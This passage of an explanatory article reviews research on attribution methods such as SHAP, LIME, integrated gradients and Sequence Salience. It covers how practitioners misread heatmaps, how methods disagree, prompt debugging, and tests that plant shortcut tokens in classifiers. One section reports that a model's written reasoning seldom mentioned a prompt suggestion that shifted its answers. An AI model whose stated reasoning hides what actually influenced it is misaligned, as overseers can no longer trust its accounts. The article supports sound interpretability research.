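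The chart correctly showed that the model treated 38 as a special age, but the participant used it to excuse the fault it had revealed, so a more faithful method would not have helped. Another participant, who did not fully understand SHAP, reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". In the 2026 survey, 47.1% of respondents gave a similar reason for choosing a popular method. Two participants, by contrast, used their tool too little because it did not explain enough. One of them, who worked with SHAP, wanted to go back and check every answer after realising how easy it was to misread the scores.

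The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and the same two tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, so they had not ignored the charts. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other participants did, and were about as willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants thought the model was ready to deploy.

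Most participants did not know what the scores meant. When asked to describe the score axis on a chart explaining one prediction, 5.6% answered accurately, 16.4% answered partly accurately, 23.4% only repeated the axis title, and 54.6% did not understand it. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. Participants who used InterpretML answered more questions correctly than those who used SHAP and found the task less demanding, which suggests that SHAP, the most popular tool, is not the easiest to read.

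People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of real and rearranged charts. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that people can learn to use the tools more critically.

The study used tabular data, and its participants had not built the model and did not have to live with the consequences of deploying it. People may be more careful with their own product. Highlighted text has no axis to misread, but its colours still stand for scores, and a developer who doesn't know whether a score measures a change in probability or the size of a gradient can't say what dark red means. Text may even make a fault easier to explain away. Almost anyone can think of a reason why "killed" would make a message sound abusive,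 but explaining why people should suddenly earn more at 38 takes some effort.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

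Participants judged whether methods disagreed by checking whether the top five to ten features were the same, in the same order and with the same signs. They did not count a difference in scores as disagreement, and all but one said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable because the methods measure different things. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another, and would trust the prediction only if the first explanation was right.

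Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Four of them compare the k highest-scoring features from two explanations, ranked by size without regard to sign:

feature agreement = number of features on both lists ÷ k

Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position on both lists. Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose two methods explain the help desk's complaint and k is 4. The results here are invented.

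| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | footer (+) | footer (+) |
| 2 | "killed" (+) | "killed" (−) |
| 3 | "please" (−) | "update" (+) |
| 4 | "update" (+) | "thank" (−) |

The lists share the footer, "killed" and "update", so feature agreement is 3/4. Only the footer and "killed" have the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 2/4. Sign agreement is also 2/4, because the methods give the same sign to the footer and "update" but not to "killed". Signed rank agreement is 1/4, since only the footer matches in both position and sign. Two other measures compare how the methods rank features that the practitioner has chosen, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

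The researchers applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. Their text model sorted sentences from news articles into four topics, and they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of the average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, but this measure is very strict. If one method puts a new word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement falls to zero, although the lists still share ten of their eleven words. Other measures showed more agreement. LIME's ranking of all the words had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods' rankings, and Kernel SHAP's had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Disagreement was worse for text than for tables, possibly because a sentence has more features to rank. The text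 model was an LSTM, an older type of network than those in today's language models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with another 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to find out how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed each participant five pairs of charts, which they had picked to vary in how much the two charts agreed. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending, but they came from different methods. Participants said the two charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases.

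When two methods disagreed, participants could choose either one or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one chart matched the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

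Intuition is a poor guide to choosing an attribution method because people who rely on it favour the explanation that seems more plausible. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. If the model did rely on those features, that explanation would be the one most worth investigating. Theory is a better basis for the choice if it leads people to the method that fits their question, but no method is best for every question.

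The study's format may have encouraged such shortcuts, since participants had only the charts and some background information. But they described similar habits at work. Fourteen said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own jobs. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as choosing a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

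If two methods disagree about a word, a developer who can run the model can try a counterfactual edit, changing the word to see how the output changes. The edit may answer the question that led the developer to compare the methods, though it will not show which method is right in general. Agreement is also worth checking, because LIME and Kernel SHAP can both work by deleting words, and both may go wrong if the classifier reacts strangely to broken sentences.

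### Perpetual intermediates

One round of training is unlikely to be enough to improve practitioners' habits. In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) studied 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. The researchers traced these difficulties to how people formulated their problems, the social nature of the investigations, and a lack of standard practices among teams with different functions.

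Ashtari and colleagues then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. The researchers considered even those who called themselves experts to be "perpetual intermediates", an interaction design term for people who soon stop being beginners but never use a tool enough to master it. They suggest that such people benefit from regular teaching about interpretability methods while they work, whatever their experience with models or tools.

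This makes sense because a developer may need attribution for two days after a complaint and not again for three months. By then they may have forgotten whether a negative score means that a word lowered the abuse score or mattered less, and the package may have a new default setting. The next problem may also involve a different model or kind of output. A course at the start of the job would not cover all this, but a short note next to the scores on what the tool removed and what the colours measure would be there when the developer needed it.

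In the help desk example, the developer can run the attribution tool and find that the footer has a high score, but needs other people to work out what the score means and what to do about it. Someone who maintains the website knows which form adds the footer, and a support agent knows whether customers who use that form tend to be angry. A product manager decides whether delaying a polite complaint by a day is serious enough to justify changing the filter.

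If every team records such an investigation differently, the next team has to start again. A saved highlight is little use to a colleague who doesn't know which model version produced it, what the method substituted for a missing word, or whether anyone checked the result with an edit. Ryan Mullins and Ian Tenney, two of the study's researchers, later worked on Sequence Salience, a tool for debugging prompts.

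## How is attribution used to debug a prompt?

Debugging a prompt means finding and changing the part that causes a bad reply. Developers often do this by eye. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) found that 68% of surveyed developers who build software containing prompts thought support for debugging by reading the prompt would be helpful, and 66% thought the same of comparing two versions. Developers can use attribution scores to decide which parts of the prompt to read first. They still have to compare versions, because they can only see what a change does by rerunning the prompt.

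### From a surprising sentence to a faulty example

Tenney and colleagues built Sequence Salience to help developers debug prompts. The developer enters a prompt, reads the model's reply and selects the sentence that surprised them. The tool then shows a heatmap of all the text before that sentence, with darker colours for higher scores. The developer reads the dark passages and edits the prompt. The tool generates a new reply, which the developer can examine in the same way.

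The main illustration is an imaginary developer whose app recommends dishes from a restaurant menu. The prompt contains three worked examples, all for a diner who likes sweet food and dislikes onions and garlic.

| Dish | Analysis in the prompt | Recommendation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macaron | Sweet, with many flavours | Has to try it |
| Onion soup | Contains onions, which the diner dislikes | Has to try it |
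| Sourdough baguette | Usually great in France | Likely to be good |

During testing, the developer enters a description of a diner who likes cheese, can't eat eggs and is considering a Quiche Lorraine. The model correctly describes the quiche as a savoury tart with cheese and eggs, but adds, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

The developer selects this recommendation and asks for scores by sentence. The analysis of the onion soup is shaded very dark. That analysis is correct, but the next line recommends the soup anyway. The developer concludes that someone probably made a copying mistake, corrects that line and runs the prompt again to check the fix.

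The darkest sentence was therefore next to the mistake, and the developer still had to notice the contradiction. A careful reader could have found it without a heatmap in a prompt with three examples, though a heatmap might save a lot of reading in a prompt with fifty. Tenney and colleagues don't report what the model recommended after the correction, so it is unclear how much of the bad advice was due to the faulty example. The model might have recommended food too readily even without it.

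The developer then adds two principles to the start of the prompt, asking the model to write a brief analysis and to be clear about whether a dish suits someone with a dietary restriction. The recommendation becomes "Not suitable for you", and the heatmap gives equally high scores to the principle about dietary restrictions and to the analysis the model has just written. This is encouraging, but a high score does not prove that the principle was necessary. The developer could test this by deleting the principle and seeing whether the model recommends the quiche again.

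### A more focused heatmap and the same wrong answer

Another of Tenney and colleagues' cases uses a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The prompt breaks the solution into short questions and answers, some with annotations that repeat the calculation in a form meant for software. The model picks the right numbers for the next step but gets the calculation wrong. When the developer scores the prompt word by word, the scores are spread evenly over all the earlier answers.

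The developer suspects that the annotations are distracting the model, removes them and compares the two versions. The scores are now much higher for the numbers the calculation needs, but the answer is still wrong. The developer decides that the model is bad at arithmetic and may need a calculator.

The edit changed the heatmap as the developer had hoped, and it would have looked like a success from the heatmap alone. But the rerun showed that the annotations were not the cause, or at least not the only one. The developer therefore avoided spending an afternoon rewording the prompt when the problem was in the model.

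The tool's builders supplied these cases as illustrations, and their paper includes no user study. The cases used Gemma models with about two and seven billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. The leading models of 2026 would probably not make either mistake, though a contradictory example can still confuse a person or a model reading the prompt. Tenney and colleagues describe most attribution methods as useful heuristics that do not causally predict what a model will do.

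### Why the choice of segments matters

A long prompt can have thousands of tokens, and a separate colour for each one is hard to read. Sequence Salience can add up the token scores within words, sentences, lines or paragraphs, or within units that the developer defines with a search pattern. In the restaurant prompt, a line is a sensible unit because each line serves one purpose.

Adding up attribution scores can favour long segments. Suppose a developer at the help desk scores three parts of the prompt that drafts replies. The scores in this example are invented.

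| Segment | Token scores | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy, 60 tokens | 0.01 each | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "Never promise a refund", 4 tokens | 0.10 each | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Customer's message, 50 tokens | 0.50 for "twice", 0 for the rest | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The policy has the highest sum, the instruction has the highest average, and the message contains the highest single score. The sum is reasonable if the developer wants to know how much the whole policy contributed. But if all the scores are positive, as they are for a gradient norm, padding the policy with harmless sentences could only raise its total. With averages, one decisive word in a long message barely raises the message's score.

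Long segments also cover more of the screen with colour. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge both problems but say that in their examples, short, unimportant segments did not score highly and important segments were easy to spot. They call this evidence anecdotal. Their tool also lets the developer switch back to individual tokens, where they would quickly see that "twice" accounts for the whole score of the customer's message.

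### Segments that users choose themselves

The best way to divide a prompt depends on the question, and sentence breaks may be in the wrong places. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user separate out any phrase. The tool removes whole segments in different combinations and scores them with Kernel SHAP, so it doesn't need to add up token scores. It also works with models that return only text. For each altered input, it collects ten responses and counts how many meet a condition set by the user, such as containing the word "no".

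In one example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The model correctly answers no. Sentence-level attribution scores highlight the relevant sentences, but the user wants to know whether the model took into account that tartare is the *only* dish. The user then scores the phrases "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" separately, and both receive high scores.

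CafGa also rates each explanation by removing segments, starting with the highest-scoring, and measuring how quickly the answer changes, and by adding them back in the same order. The rating rose from 0.77 to 0.96 after the user divided the sentences. Some increase is expected, because the tool can now remove a key phrase without removing the harmless words around it. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is somewhat circular, because it removes text to test scores that were themselves based on removing text. They conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning. A more direct check would be to change "only dish" to "most popular dish" and see whether the model starts to recommend the restaurant.

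Scoring custom segments can require many model responses. With 20 segments, the standard sampling limit is 2,088 altered inputs, or 20,880 responses at ten for each input. In interactive use, CafGa takes only as many samples as it can collect in a reasonable time, so the user gets rougher scores.

Boyle and colleagues tested CafGa in two stages. In the first, ten people used it to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task, including prompts with faulty examples inspired by the restaurant case. Six had experience with machine learning, and none of the ten had worked with attribution before. The experienced group rated the tool's ease of use at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other four rated it at 3.0. But those four gave the higher rating for how much the tool helped them understand the model, 6.3 compared with 5.8.

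Four other people, all of whom worked with AI, then compared these human-made explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen starts with large segments and divides only the highest-scoring one, while PartitionSHAP scores nested groups of words. The judges chose the explanation that best informed them about the model's decision and whether it was correct. They preferred the human-made explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

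The preference is clear, but it rests on at most 40 choices, made by four people judging ten sets of explanations. The human-made explanations had their largest advantage on questions that required several facts, where they won 75% of the time. On the faulty prompts, the task closest to debugging, they tied with PartitionSHAP at 50% each. People may also prefer segments chosen by another person because those segments are easier to read, whether or not the scores are more accurate.

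### Requirements as segments

Programmers often give a model a description of the code they want, with several requirements in one paragraph. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatureSHAP, which automatically divides such a description into its requirements. A language model chooses the boundaries and has to copy the text exactly. If the input is code, an ordinary program for analysing code divides it into statements. FeatureSHAP then removes different combinations of segments, generates new outputs and calculates Shapley values from how similar the new outputs are to the original. A 200-token description divided into eight segments has 256 combinations, few enough to run them all.

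A low score for a requirement is ambiguous. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts vowels and ignores case, and the requirement about case scores close to zero. Vitale and colleagues point out that the model may have overlooked the requirement, or may have been likely to ignore case without it. The programmer has to read or test the code to find out which, and nothing needs fixing if the function counts "A" and "a" alike.

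To check the method, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into the inputs, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves. They kept only the cases where the output stayed identical, so the irrelevant sentence should score close to zero. Its median score was zero for all four models on both tasks, and its average was between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scores. But this is an easy test for a method that measures changes in the output, because the researchers had already discarded every case where the sentence changed it.

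In a harder version, the inserted text came from another task in the same collection. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons than GPT-5-mini, which had to guess the scores from the text alone. The other two comparisons showed no significant difference. The averages were close, at 0.009 to 0.035 for FeatureSHAP and 0.014 to 0.031 for the guesses. A good reader can recognise an irrelevant sentence without running the model that produced the output. It's less clear how well FeatureSHAP ranks the requirements that do matter, which is what a programmer would use it for.

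Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their own academic network. Almost half (48.6%) were PhD students, 21.6% were master's students and 18.9% worked in industry. Each saw six examples with highlighted inputs, three where a model had written code and three where it had summarised code. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but one code-writing example had a median of 3 for faithfulness.

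To rate faithfulness, participants judged whether the darkest parts were the most important to the output. They could not see what the model had relied on, so their answers measure plausibility. Their comments about usefulness are more informative. One participant would have rewritten the prompt after seeing that the model gave little weight to a part about regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Another worried about overlooking requirements that weren't highlighted: "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well". Highlights could make a review worse in this way even if every score were accurate.

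### Feeling helped and finding the fault

Neither study measured whether attribution helped people fix anything. Participants in the CafGa study worked with prompts that contained mistakes, but the published results cover ratings and preferences, not how many mistakes they found. Participants in the FeatureSHAP survey gave their opinion on whether the highlights would help them accept, change or reject an output.

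*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested whether language models could help programmers by rewriting Python's error messages. Participants saw benefits in the rewritten messages, but they did not reliably fix more errors, fix them faster or need fewer attempts. Those messages were written explanations rather than attribution scores, so heatmaps might do better. Still, a favourable rating of an explanation is weak evidence that it will help people find more faults.

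To test directly whether heatmaps help, researchers could give developers prompts with known faults and show heatmaps to half of the developers. They would count the correct repairs, time them and check whether the repairs introduced new faults. Ideally, the test would include some faults that no change to the prompt could fix, as in the arithmetic case, because a heatmap might encourage people to keep editing. The next section covers controlled tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour, which is a different skill from debugging.

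### Which failures can a heatmap explain?

Tan and colleagues asked how many real failures leave visible traces in the attribution scores. They collected failures from Qwen3 models of up to four billion parameters on four benchmarks, which test instruction following, long agent tasks, mathematics and coding. For each failure with a clear wrong token and a suitable alternative, two researchers judged whether the AttnLRP heatmap revealed what had gone wrong.

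For instruction following, agent tasks and coding, the heatmap helped explain the failure in most of the usable cases. A closer analysis of 57 cases from the three benchmarks with short prompts found a clue in the heatmap in 34. But only 17% to 41% of failures were usable, depending on the benchmark, so the heatmaps explained fewer than one in five failures on the agent tasks. Relaxing the conditions for a usable case might help. In a check on 12 failures, an average of about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same when a different alternative token was chosen.

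In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to something relevant. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against that comma, but it did so only when the researchers scored the same text with the larger Qwen3-4B.

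To find this fault, a developer has to know which words should matter and notice that they have little colour. Too much weight on irrelevant text is easier to spot, because that text is dark. In one coding task, a function had to work with two numbers in either order, but the small model copied the order from the function's first line. The symbols from that line had high attribution scores.

Errors in mathematics were harder to debug. In one, the model worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The problem contained no misleading word. As in Tenney and colleagues' arithmetic case, the fault was probably in the calculation, and attribution scores for the input can't show how a model calculates.

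These results also depend on who reads the heatmaps. The two researchers each judged whether the scores explained a failure. Before they discussed their definitions, they agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the coding cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding cases. Two developers looking at the same prompt for the first time could easily disagree about what the colours mean.

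Tan and colleagues then tested the scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. A simple gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. Finding two or so tokens that could change the model's choice is impressive because the agent prompts were very long.

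The paper calls these changes fixes, but a model that no longer prefers one wrong word may produce another. The prompt may also need the masked words. If masking "Quiche" stopped the model from recommending the quiche, the developer still couldn't delete the name of the dish. Tan and colleagues do not compare their results with masking tokens at random, which would show how easily the model's output changes anyway. They suggest developers could use the scores to decide which parts of a prompt to rewrite, but did not test how well the rewritten prompts work.

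### Testing a suspected cause

Practitioners with several methods available seem to combine attribution with other evidence. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, gave eight practitioners a toolkit with AttnLRP, SHAP, integrated gradients and ten other tests, and watched them look for faults in a language model for about half an hour. Seven began with a baseline run before trying more advanced methods, although one of them edited the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) during setup. Five described starting with a few samples before moving on to the full set. All eight combined several kinds of evidence. One said that SHAP "helped me get the confirmation that the model was not really working well". Others struggled to tell what a method's output meant or what to do next. The sessions were short and the participants were contacts of the thesis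 supervisors, but their approach fits the evidence about heatmaps.

Suppose the help desk's model drafts a reply telling a customer that a refund will take 30 days, although the refund period in the prompt is five days. The developer first saves the prompt, the model version and the settings, then generates 20 drafts from the original prompt. Twelve contain the wrong deadline, which gives the developer a baseline to compare a repair with.

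Next, the developer selects the words "30 days" and scores each sentence of the prompt. The highest score belongs to an example reply to a customer with a closed account, which also mentions 30 days. The policy sentence scores very low. The developer hypothesises that the model copies the deadline from the example and that it overlooks the policy, and tests each hypothesis with a separate edit. They also change a low-scoring example to check whether any edit at all would change the output. The results in this illustration are invented.

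| Version of the prompt | Drafts with the wrong deadline |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20 |
| Example changed from 30 days to five | 1 of 20 |
| Policy repeated at the end | 8 of 20 |
| Low-scoring example reworded | 11 of 20 |

The example is clearly a cause. Repeating the policy may have helped a little, but a difference between 12 and 8 could easily be chance. If the developer had generated only one new draft after each edit, even a useless edit would have seemed to work about 40% of the time. Some settings make a model give nearly the same reply on every run, so 20 drafts are little more informative than one. With those settings, the developer needs to vary the customer's message instead.

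Reading the model's own reasoning cannot replace these runs, because the reasoning may not mention what influenced the answer. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge who was at fault in descriptions of ethical disputes. A DeepSeek model's accuracy was 72.3% without a suggestion in the prompt that the writer was in the wrong, and 62.5% with it. The researchers found an explicit mention of the suggestion in only 113 of the model's 500 responses.

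Im and colleagues also used attribution to decide what to test. They trained a small add-on to imitate the effect of the suggestion by changing the model's internal values. They then scored each change and removed some of them to measure their real effects. The median correlation between scores and effects was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers therefore used the scores to form hypotheses, which they tested on the original model. Because they scored internal changes rather than words in a prompt, the help desk can't use these figures to judge how accurate its heatmap is.

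The edit that confirmed the cause may still be a bad fix. If refunds to closed accounts really do take 30 days, the edited example is now false, and it might be better to say in the example that the longer deadline applies only to closed accounts. The developer would then generate new sets of drafts for the original message and for customers who have closed their accounts, since the old prompt may have been giving those customers the right answer.

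## Do attributions show what the model relied on, and do they help predict what it will do?

The developer who fixed the refund deadline checked the heatmap result with an edit and 20 new drafts. Anyone who skips that check is trusting that the attribution method found what the model used, and normally nobody knows that in advance. Researchers have got around this by setting up cases where they already know what the model uses.

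### Finding a planted word

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to depend on special tokens that appeared nowhere in the original texts. They used two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each training set by 20% with real texts that had the special tokens inserted at random positions. In the added texts, only the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token was enough. In another, the token counted only if a second special token was also present. In the last, the order of two tokens determined the label.

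To confirm that the classifiers had learned these shortcuts, the researchers tested them on new texts whose labels depended on nothing else. The classifiers got almost 100% right, while identical ones trained on the original texts got 50%, no better than guessing. A faithful method should therefore give the planted tokens the highest scores. The researchers measured this as follows:

precision = number of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens ÷ k

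Here k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, one or two. The table gives the lowest and highest average precision across the nine combinations of text collection and shortcut.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.59 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.00 |

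The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM its precision for two-token shortcuts was about 0.5, as if it had found only one of the two tokens. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, did much worse than the gradient norm on BERT. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline instead of zeros improved its results, but its lowest precision was still only 0.47.

Small implementation choices also affected precision. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, instead of measuring the gradient's size, meant that positive and negative entries could cancel out, and precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. For BERT on Wikipedia comments, LIME's precision for a single planted token was 0.67 with 100 altered copies of each comment, compared with 0.98 with 1,000.

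BERT and LSTMs are old models, so a team can't use these figures to choose a method for a current LLM. The procedure is more useful than the ranking. The help desk's team could add an invented footer to some messages in a copy of its training data, label those messages according to the footer, retrain the filter on that copy and check which tool highlights the footer. A tool that misses the footer has failed an easy test, because a single cue that decides the label should be easier to find than several cues that each contribute a little.

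### Finding the example that settles a rule

Generative models can pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, without further training. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which only one example settles the rule. Suppose a prompt contains examples that turn "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh". The rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. Another example turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", which fits only the first rule. If the model then turns "i" into "iii", it has apparently used that example, so a good attribution method should give the example a high score.

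The researchers created five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that only required looking up a value in the prompt. They fine-tuned six models, ranging from 2 to 27 billion parameters, on each task before testing them, and used only the questions that the models answered correctly. With ten examples in the prompt, a random choice would pick the deciding one 10% of the time.

Erasure, which removes one example at a time, was generally the most accurate method. The gradient norm often beat the more elaborate gradient methods, and integrated gradients was the least accurate of them on all six tasks. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better on larger models, especially in two of the tasks. But in tests of the smallest model, its answers got worse as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, while the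 gradient methods held up. Ye and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP.

With Gemma-2-2B, even erasure gave the deciding example the highest score only 50% to 56% of the time in four of the tasks. The researchers found out why by removing that example and checking the model's answers. One task asked for either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the others. Without the deciding example, the model got 98% of the answers right when position was the correct rule and 0.5% when it was not, because it used position by default. When the default was correct, removing the example made no difference, so the example got a low score.

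Ye and colleagues treat this as a limitation of erasure, but the low score may be accurate. A person would have needed the example, but the model would have given the same answer without it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that models may not approach the tasks as intended. FeatureSHAP's low scores for a programmer's requirements are ambiguous for the same reason.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot guarantee

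*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two assumptions people often make about attribution scores are unsafe for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. One is that increasing a feature with a positive score would raise the output further. The other is that changing a feature with a score of zero would do nothing.

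A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also needs two assumptions about the model and its inputs:

1. The feature can vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
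2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in a chosen way inside that neighbourhood and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. The user sees only the attribution scores. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance that they correctly recognise the second. Both are worst cases, calculated for the model with that behaviour on which the user does worst. The theorem is:

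specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

This can happen, for example, with two hypothetical abuse filters that look only at the number of exclamation marks in a message. The message being explained has five, and the baseline has none.

| Exclamation marks | Score from filter A | Score from filter B |
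|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 (the message) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Any complete method must give the exclamation marks a score of 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 for both filters, even though one more exclamation mark would raise filter A's score and lower filter B's. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the customer wanted to know what the next exclamation mark would do. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem is general, because for any attribution score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the set has both.

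This result is about guarantees, so SHAP may still be right about some models. For example, a user who knows that a model is linear can read its behaviour from the scores. The researchers therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

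None of these experiments used text, and the theorem does not transfer neatly to text. Integrated gradients works on embeddings, which can vary continuously, but SHAP for text usually treats a word as either present or absent, so there is no range of values to test. Scores for words can still mislead in a similar way. In the earlier review that read "not bad", "bad" had a Shapley value of −0.05, although deleting it would have made the review's score 0.30 less positive.

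Direct testing can give the guarantee that the scores cannot. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can change it at random n times within the range of interest and check for a large enough change in the output. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting a real effect as at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (L × δ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the largest change to the feature, and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting an effect. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features may act together. For ten features under the same conditions, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect. A narrow question needs far fewer. The help desk's developer needed only two runs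 to learn what deleting the footer did to the abuse score.

### Can people use explanations to predict outputs?

A designer who reads an explanation of one output usually wants to know what the model will do with other inputs. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. To measure this, researchers show the observer an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and ask them to predict the new output. They then compare the accuracy of predictions made with and without the explanation.

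*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) was an early test with people. In it, 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about the outputs of two classifiers. One classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other predicted people's incomes from a table. In some tasks the students made predictions for edited inputs, and in others for new inputs after studying 16 examples. Hase and Bansal chose inputs that each classifier got wrong half the time, to keep students from doing well just by working out the correct label.

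Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points for incomes but only 1.0 point for reviews. The estimate for reviews had a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so LIME may have helped noticeably or made predictions worse. None of the other four kinds of explanation clearly helped with reviews either.

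One film review shows why word scores can be hard to use. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated it negative when "bittersweet" was changed to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had given every word in the original a score below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that changing three words would reverse the result. After seeing one of the explanations, students made the right prediction 7 times out of 13.

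The students could not reliably tell which explanations would help them. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for whether it showed why the system had made its decision. LIME had the highest average rating for text, at 4.8, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. A team that asks users which explanation method they like may therefore learn little about which one helps them predict the system's decisions.

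### Renaming two parameters

Researchers who want to repeat such tests with LLMs need many examples of odd behaviour whose causes they can check. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE to find them automatically. It works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 replies to each.
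2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and counts how often the behaviour occurs. It runs between 5 and 15 of these experiments, some of them to rule out other causes.
4. A judge, also a language model, checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

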